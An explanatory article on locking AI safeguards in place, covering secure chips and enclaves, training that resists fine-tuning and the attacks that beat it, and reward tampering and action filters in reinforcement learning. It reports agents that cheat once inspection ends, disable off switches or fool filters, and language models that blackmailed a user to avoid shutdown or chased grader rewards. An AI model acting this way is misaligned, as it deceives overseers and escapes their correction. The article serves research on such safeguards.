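Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because no signal could travel further and back in that time. An owner can make the chip seem more distant by adding a delay, but can't make it seem closer. This works only if the signing key is still in the chip, so the chip also needs some protection against physical attack.

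The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

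*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass the act, though it has done so every year for half a century. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Audits and location signals might meet that requirement, but an enclosure that destroys a 1,200-watt chip when opened almost certainly would not. The bill's only provision for stronger protection instructs the department to study further safeguards.

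## Sealing a model's weights against retraining

The vehicle's speed limit is a line of text, so a module can hash it, sign it and compare commands with it. Many of an AI model's rules aren't stored as text. A chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas because its developer trained it on examples of refusals, which slightly changed billions of weights. The developer can't pick out the weights that contain the rule and lock only those.

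Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training them on different examples. Companies routinely use this process, called *fine-tuning*, to adapt models to their own work, but it can also remove a model's refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which a few steps were enough to do this. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

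### Signed weights

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. A hospital that downloads a signed model can confirm that nobody has retrained it since the developer signed it.

The signature doesn't stop a person who wants to use a retrained version. In the vehicle, a program in the secure boot chain rejects any file without a valid signature, and the owner can't easily remove that program. On a personal computer, the user decides which programs run, so they can retrain the model and load the new weights without a signature, which the model doesn't need to run.

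A developer who publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them. Rollback protection depends on a device that keeps a version counter, and a downloaded file has no counter. If the developer finds a dangerous fault and releases a corrected model, every copy of the old one still works.

### Weights inside an enclave

A developer can also let people use a model without giving them a readable file. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration that this non-profit built with the company Mithril Security. A *custodian* owns a valuable model, and a *borrower* wants to run it in his own building, but the custodian doesn't trust him with the weights. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

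1. The custodian sends the borrower a server with an enclave. The enclave holds a program for running models, but no model.
2. The enclave sends an attestation to the custodian's own server.
3. The custodian checks the attestation and sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. Whenever the borrower asks a question, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that he has some of his quota left.
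5. If he has, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer.

The custodian can stop all use by switching off its own server, because the enclave then gets no approvals. A borrower can't block this by unplugging the network cable, since that also cuts off approvals. But a power cut at the custodian's office also stops every borrower.

The borrower can't fine-tune the model because the enclave's program accepts only questions. As with IBM's CCA software, this protection depends on which commands the program accepts, and a command for exporting or updating the weights would remove it.

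The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical image model, on an Intel processor without a graphics processor. The Future of Life Institute called it "not necessarily deployable as is" because it was slow and its hardware had known attacks. Mithril Security has since stopped maintaining the underlying software, and in 2025 the WireTap researchers attacked the type of processor the server used, a third-generation Xeon. The borrower has physical access to the server, and with a stolen attestation key he could pose as an enclave and have the custodian send him the model.

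Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes a similar design for large models in the cloud. The weights stay encrypted in storage. A key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose attestation matches an approved program. Whoever can change the key service's rules can therefore get the weights, so the location of the service matters:

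- *In the developer's cloud account.* This is the most convenient option. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can edit the rules and decrypt the weights, and so might the cloud company.
- *On the developer's own machine.* The cloud company then has no control over the rules, but the developer has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network.
- *Inside the enclave.* The key never leaves the enclave. According to the white paper, a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels. It is also difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

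If the developer retires an enclave program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program, let it obtain the key, and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The developer can prevent this by removing retired programs from the list.

The white paper covers only running a finished model. During ordinary training, the weights are readable on the developer's machines, where an employee with access could copy or retrain them. The developer can destroy the readable copies afterwards or train the model inside an enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such an enclave to others. They suggest that even the developer might not want direct access to the weights of the most dangerous models.

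Some companies that keep their weights private also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a separate copy of the model on them. Qi and colleagues point out that customers can use this update channel to remove safeguards. An enclave around the weights wouldn't prevent this, because the company itself is making the change.

### Training a model to resist retraining

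Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build in this protection with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Unlike ordinary safety training, which improves the model's current behaviour, TAR is meant to improve how the model would behave after somebody has attacked it.

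The method begins with a model in which the developer has already suppressed some dangerous knowledge by simpler means. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material, as an attacker would. In the main experiments, each simulated attack lasted 64 steps.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles such material.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would be less successful.
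4. In the same adjustment, preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The main experiments used 750 rounds. This is a two-level optimisation, because each adjustment by the defender depends on the result of a complete attack. Write θ for the weights. The defender looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

a × (average of D(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b × R(θ)

D is low when the model still lacks the restricted knowledge after an attack, and R is low when it does ordinary tasks as well as before. The numbers a and b set the balance between these two aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1.

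Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect all 64 steps of an attack takes too much computation. TAR therefore calculates how to change θ as if the attack would shift the weights by the same amount from any starting point. This is only an approximation, because the steps of a real attack depend on the starting weights.

The choice of D also made a big difference. When D rewarded errors by the attacker's copy, the trained model's errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words.

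They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They measured expert knowledge related to weapons with WMDP, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. They ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on each model, usually for 500 steps. LLMU, in the last column, was the most resistant of the four other methods in their main comparison.

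| Quiz topic | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | LLMU after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

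Averages also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who tries 26 methods will keep the model produced by the most successful one. Tamirisa and colleagues did report that TAR held up less reliably against some kinds of fine-tuning, including less compute-intensive methods that train only a small number of added weights.

### Running TAR's tests again

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the models that TAR's developers had released. They ran three attacks from the original study five times each with the original code, changing only the random choices made during training. The original study had reported that two of these attacks failed completely on the biosecurity quiz and that the third reached about 45%. In the new tests, all three exceeded 60% in their best runs, not far below the unprotected model's score.

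The published results were a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, though nothing suggests that they were wrong, since they were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. If an attack works once in five tries, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, and each try takes few resources. Qi and colleagues also found that a slight change to the training settings made the attack succeed much more consistently.

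A low quiz score did not always mean that the knowledge was gone. An early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format, as if the knowledge had been removed. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions as a chat, it scored over 45% without any fine-tuning, which showed that the knowledge was still there. TAR's developers released a second version that no longer had this problem, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

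The damage went well beyond biology, and the weapons quiz alone would not have revealed it. On a test of school mathematics, the second version scored 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Its programming score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, and on one test the rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR could resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their study and thanks them for discussions, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. TAR is now mainly of historical interest. It was an early demonstration that a defender could make some attacks harder, and it showed that such claims need careful testing.

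### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR hides knowledge that the model already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep the model from learning it, by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts labelled, then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

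O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a cruder filter that removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens of text, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

Before using the WMDP quiz, they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

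The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the quiz. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models.

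This result is much better than TAR's, plausibly because fine-tuning can quickly bring back knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the attacker's examples. An attacker can still provide those examples, and the attack text amounted to less than 0.06% of the original training data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour for each processor. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would resist a $100,000 attack.

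An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues added a scientific abstract containing the answer to the question, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that a model with a search tool may add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is weaker for tasks where the hard part is understanding the search results.

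They also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping the models would resist learning the truth even better. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' quiz scores, possibly because the false texts still made them familiar enough with biology to help them guess.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when it is supplied as text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by storing the knowledge in a database and giving only trusted users access to it. An enforcement module can control who reads a database, which it can't do for knowledge spread across the weights.

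Filtering suits rules about what a model should know much better than rules about how it should behave. A model can work without detailed knowledge of virology, but a driving model needs the concept of driving at 80 km/h, and a model that knows nothing about deception would be bad at recognising fraud.

### Independent tests in 2026

The broadest independent comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applied nine kinds of attack to 21 models with published weights, including five that other researchers had specially protected. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 sets of training settings, as a determined attacker might. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that agrees to everything is less dangerous if it has become incompetent.

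A scoring program rated answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

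TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the protected model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, while the unprotected one scored about 45%. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

The defences did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. A method called Booster, with settings tuned for the test, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose limits like these on its customers. Such defences might also help honest users, because Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

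Their tests concern refusals and don't include models with filtered training data, so they neither confirm nor contradict the findings of O'Brien and colleagues. The figure of 10,000 steps still calls for caution because it comes from the people who built the models. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result outside testers had confirmed was several hundred.

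Counting retraining steps may be the wrong test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights, because they can more easily manipulate its prompts or internal calculations.

### Why there is no proof like the one for a signature

A security proof for a digital signature typically shows that anyone who can forge the signature can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. If they are right, the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The evidence for the defences for published weights is a list of attacks that failed, so Anderson's warning about the tiger teams applies to them as well.

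It is hard to see how anyone could construct a comparable proof for weights. A signature is secure because the attacker lacks the private key, but the holder of a published model has the whole model. Forgery also has an exact definition, because Verify returns either "true" or "false", while "dangerous knowledge" can only be measured roughly. For example, the early TAR model scored 25% or 45% on the same questions depending on their format.

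The proof would also have to cover every possible change to the model. Qi and colleagues describe an "enormous space of potential modifications", which includes deleting parts of the model as well as retraining it. Current theory can't predict what a large model will be able to do after one particular course of training, let alone after every course an attacker could afford.

Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would give complete protection, but would also make the model useless. The difficulty is keeping the model able to help a medical student while permanently removing its ability to help a poisoner, when both kinds of help draw on much of the same biology.

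Even a perfect defence could only make misuse harder, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can train a new model without safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with that much computing power. A reasonable claim about a defence would therefore state the resources an attacker would need to defeat it. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

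The comparison is useful but overstates the model's security. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a guard to arrive, but nobody interrupts someone retraining a downloaded model at home. That person can try for months and, once successful, publish the result so nobody else has to repeat the work.

### When the model itself needs repair

In their research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Critch and Krueger (2020) raise the objection that techniques for stopping people from modifying an AI system could also stop them from correcting a bad one.

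The objection applies especially to resistance that developers train into the weights, which has no update channel. The vehicle's manufacturer can correct a mistake in the speed file by signing a new one, but TAR-style training makes certain changes harder for everyone, authorised or not, including a university that wants the model to answer ordinary biology questions again.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the untreated weights, correcting that copy and releasing a new version. Users who have only the treated model can't do this. An earlier copy would also help little if the developer built in the resistance throughout training and only later found that the behaviour it protected was wrong.

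The problem is mostly hypothetical for now, because a repairer can undo the tested defences about as easily as an attacker can. It would become serious if the defences started to work. Filtering carries less of this risk because it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge and doesn't try to obstruct later training. An enclave also allows repair, because the custodian can send it a corrected model. But the custodian decides what counts as a correction, and the borrower has to accept it or stop using the model.

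## Sealed rewards and filters in reinforcement learning

Sealing a model's finished weights preserves whatever training put into them, including mistakes. A developer might therefore prefer to seal the process that shapes the model's behaviour. For many AI systems, part of that process is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer lets an agent act, scores the results, and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program often computes the score, and the developer can sign it and run it in an enclave like any other program.

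### Training by reward

Suppose a company trains the delivery vehicle's driving program in a simulator. At each step the program receives a description of the *state*, such as the vehicle's speed and position, and chooses an *action*, such as braking. A *reward function* then returns a number. It might give 10 points for each delivered parcel and take away 5 for each second above 30 km/h. The policy is the learned rule by which the program chooses its actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

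J = expected value of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about a third of a point.

The program starts out driving more or less at random, and training gradually makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. After enough rounds, the vehicle stays below 30 km/h, although the limit appears nowhere in its code. The reward function is normally not used after training, whereas an enforcement module checks commands for as long as the vehicle drives.

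Sealing the reward function protects it from people. An employee who wants faster deliveries can't quietly change the 5-point penalty to 0, and an attestation can show a regulator which reward function the company loaded. The regulator couldn't learn this from a cap on training calculations, as proposed for AI chips. But the agent in training may also be a threat, because training favours any behaviour that raises its reward.

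### What a sealed reward function leaves open

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. Anthropic compares this *reward tampering* to an employee who hacks the payroll system and adds a zero to his salary. The agent can interfere at several points:

| What the agent influences | Example from Everitt and colleagues | Effect of sealing the reward code |
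|---|---|---|
| The reward program | A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run any code through certain moves, so an agent could set its own score | Stops it, if the seal holds |
| Updates to the program | An agent replaces the manufacturer's wireless update with its own | Rejects a forged update, but not one from a person the agent has misled |
| Inputs to the program | A self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving | None |

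Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the program or its updates as tampering with the reward function, and interference with the inputs as a separate problem. They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two special squares that change the settings directly.

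The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn a point, then collect everything. A seal on the settings would prevent that. But the grid has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can still gain by walking around the user and never receiving the correction, which leaves the seal protecting the wrong settings.

In the other version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, as if taping small photographs to the lens. It earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal. A signed and attested reward program would count these fakes even if it had no bugs.

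The company could extend the seal to the camera by having the camera sign each picture. That would stop software from altering pictures on the way to the reward program, but the camera would also sign a picture of a photograph placed in front of it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They also wrote that existing agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but the 2026 experiments described below have made that out of date.

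### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues propose changing what the agent tries to maximise, so that tampering no longer helps it. Write S_t for the state at step t and θ_t for the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary agent making a plan at step k tries to maximise

R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + …

It can raise this total by changing the later reward functions. Their first remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, scores every future state with the reward function in force now:

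R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_k) + …

Suppose the driving program could change its speeding penalty from 5 to 0. It would predict that it would then drive at 80 and evaluate that outcome with its current penalty of 5, so the change would score poorly.

The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects a new reward function to change its actions, it has a reason to keep the present one, even when the developer wants to correct it. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though the present reward function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to cause or prevent an update, so it walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Developers therefore have to choose between having the agent guard its reward function against accidents and having it let people change that function.

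An agent can also treat the intended reward as unknown and people's feedback as evidence about it. It then gains nothing by corrupting the feedback, since false evidence would only mislead it. On the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the developer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and the agent can't check that specification against experience because it never observes the intended reward. It might also interrogate people by force to get information. In a variant that doesn't require the developer to specify this relationship, the agent works out which reward function people would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that one.

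None of this addresses an agent that tapes photographs over the camera lens. For this kind of input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest a reward function that examines the agent's whole history, including the taping. Such a function exists in principle whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but writing it could be as hard as programming the task directly.

Bill Hibbard's alternative is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its lens may still need an accurate record of where the diamonds are, because it could uncover the lens later. The reward function would use that record instead of the picture.

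A reward function that reads the model's beliefs would be awkward to seal, because the developer would have to update it whenever training changed how the model represents those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that stores 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fixed for the earlier version would reward the opposite behaviour in the later one.

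The remedies also depend on assumptions, for example that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues offer them as design principles and leave practical algorithms to later work. Even a perfect implementation would remove only the incentive to tamper, and someone would still have to write a good reward function.

### Would an agent protect its own goals?

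Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all goal-directed systems will protect their goals without any outside seal. He describes a system's goals by a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a value. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses actions by predicting their results and judging them by its present utility function.
2. A different utility function would make it act differently later.
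3. Those later actions would usually achieve less of what it values now.
4. It therefore rejects the change.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The same reasoning applies to cheating. A chess machine that keeps a count of its wins in memory could increase the count without playing. If its goal is to win games, it will reject this option because it predicts that changing the count wins no games. But if its goal is a high number in memory, increasing the count is the best thing it can do. The argument therefore depends on whether training has produced a goal about the world or about the score, which sealing the reward program doesn't determine.

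If Omohundro is right, a capable agent would protect its own goals from tampering, much as a seal would. Like weights trained to resist retraining, it would also obstruct repairs, unless its goals include accepting corrections.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy is less confident that capable systems will leave their goals alone. He gives the example of Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. One night it changed its standards so that making no errors was worth as much as making a new discovery, and then did nothing until morning. One of its rules searched for successful rules and listed itself as one of their authors, which gave it a very high rating.

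Lenat responded by separating the code that judged Eurisko's work from the code Eurisko could change, a simple form of sealed module. Yampolskiy expects hidden, encrypted or hardwired reward functions to work for systems below human ability. He thinks a superintelligent system would probably break the protection, persuade someone else to break it, or put pressure on its designers.

He also objects that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. He writes that if a machine gets 99% of its decisions about self-modification right but makes trillions of decisions a second, it will go astray as soon as somebody turns it on. This overstates the danger, because few of those decisions need concern self-modification, and wrongly refusing a change does little harm. A milder version of the objection is more convincing. If an agent makes 100 changes to itself and each has an independent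 1% chance of damaging its goals, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. A seal would help here because the damage would be accidental, so the agent wouldn't be trying to bypass the seal.

An agent might also change its goals deliberately. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that doing so could help it bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail. For example, an agent that visibly values keeping its word is easier to make deals with. This works only if others can observe at least part of the utility function. Attestation could let them do so, but this creates a problem for Everitt and colleagues' remedies, because the agent may gain a reason to change its reward function once other people can see it and react to it.

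Experiments offer only indirect evidence on Omohundro's argument. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes earlier test scenarios in which language models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Omohundro also predicted such self-protection, but the blackmail doesn't show that the models were defending a stable goal.

### A filter on the agent's actions

A company could instead put a sealed filter between the agent and the vehicle during training, much like the enforcement module for signed rules. The filter blocks dangerous actions immediately, but the agent also learns from what happens to the actions it proposes.

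Suppose a safe trip earns 1 point and a speeding trip earns 3, because more parcels arrive on time. When the agent proposes to speed, the filter substitutes the safe action, but it misses the proposal with probability m. A proposal to speed is then worth, on average,

(1 − m) × 1 + m × 3 = 1 + 2m

A safe proposal is worth 1, so proposing to speed is better for any m above 0. The advantage is tiny if the filter misses one proposal in a thousand, but no incentive offsets it, because a blocked proposal carries no penalty.

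The company can change this by making each blocked proposal cost 1 point, so that the agent receives −1 instead of the 1 for a safe trip:

(1 − m) × (−1) + m × 3 = 4m − 1

This exceeds 1 only when m is above one half.

| Chance that the filter misses (m) | Value of proposing to speed, no penalty | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
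| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2 |

As the top row shows, safe and unsafe proposals earn the same reward when a perfect filter is used without a penalty, so the agent has no reason to learn the difference. If the company removes the filter after training, the vehicle may speed.

The penalty also has a weakness, because m varies with the circumstances. A filter that misses 1% of proposals overall might miss 60% in fog, where a proposal to speed is worth 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4. An agent that can recognise fog will learn to propose speeding only there. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites a similar case from an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

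### Which algorithms learn to avoid the filter

The calculation assumes that the agent maximises the average reward from its proposals, but some learning algorithms don't do this. Langlois and Everitt extended the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning to include a rule that determines which action the machine performs, given the agent's policy. The rule can represent a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt then worked out what several algorithms would learn.

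*Q-learning* estimates the long-term value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action that the machine actually performed towards

R + γ × (the highest Q value in the next state)

In the speeding example, the vehicle speeds only when the filter misses, and each time it receives a reward of 3. Q-learning therefore assigns a value of 3 to speeding and 1 to safe driving, whether m is 0.5 or 0.01. The agent keeps proposing to speed as if the filter weren't there, but it has no incentive to disable the filter or hide from it.

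The penalty could backfire with Q-learning. When the filter blocks a proposal, the vehicle performs the safe action and receives −1, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of the safe action's value. To make the penalty work, the company would have to record it against the blocked proposal.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores such filters in the long run if the machine keeps performing every action in every state. A perfect filter violates that condition. If the vehicle never speeds, the algorithm gets no data on speeding, and its estimate of that action's value never changes.

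*Sarsa* is a related algorithm whose estimate uses the agent's next action instead of the best available one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish a *virtual* version, which uses the action the agent would propose next, from an *empirical* version, which uses the action the machine performs next. Virtual Sarsa ignores the filter, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa ignores it when choosing the present action but allows for it when valuing later states, so it may steer towards states where the filter interferes less. *Evolution strategies* try many variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. They take full account of the filter and can learn any way of getting past it.

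Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent gets −3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

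| Algorithm | Place it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

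Under the environment's rules, an agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well under inspection and cheats afterwards, although nobody had programmed it to deceive.

Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, despite their terrible scores, because their repeated failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. A sealed filter could help the supervisor notice such flaws by keeping a signed log of every proposal it blocks. A low number of blocked proposals would be reassuring only if the algorithm had no incentive to hide them.

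Agents that ignore interference can fail to avoid it when they should. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the effect on their later actions. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but in a test with an off switch, they learned to disable the switch. The designer can get the right behavior in both tests by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and the off switch as outside interference, but has to know in advance which is which.

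The environments are tiny, and the proofs concern algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Developers of large language models generally instead use methods that raise the probability of outputs that led to a high reward. If the developer scores the result after filtering and credits it to the model's original proposal, the model probably has the same incentive as in the 1 + 2m calculation.

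### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

Training can teach an agent the wrong aim even if the reward function is correct, the seal holds and the agent never tampers. This can happen because several aims may earn the same reward in every situation the agent meets. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result and a similar one, in which a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

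The delivery vehicle could make the same kind of mistake. If traffic in the simulator always moves at 25 km/h, a program that learns to match the speed of the car in front earns the same reward as one that learns to stay below 30 km/h. The first program would drive at 80 km/h on an open road if the car in front did. An inspector would find the reward function unaltered, and every reward it gave in training would have been correct.

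The company can reduce the risk by varying the training conditions, for example by adding fast cars. But it has to think of the variation that separates the two aims, and sealing the reward function doesn't reveal which variation is missing. An enforcement module would still hold the vehicle to 30, because it checks the command whatever the vehicle's aim. This is a good reason to keep a filter after training, at least for rules as simple as a speed limit.

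### Language models and their graders

Developers train language models with many automatic *graders*. A programming task, for example, may come with tests that the model's code must pass. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model could learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped. In many cases the grader's code is intact and runs as written, so sealing it would also protect the loophole.

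A model may also learn the more general aim of doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure the tendency, they train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer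 would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's preference between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so than for the early version.

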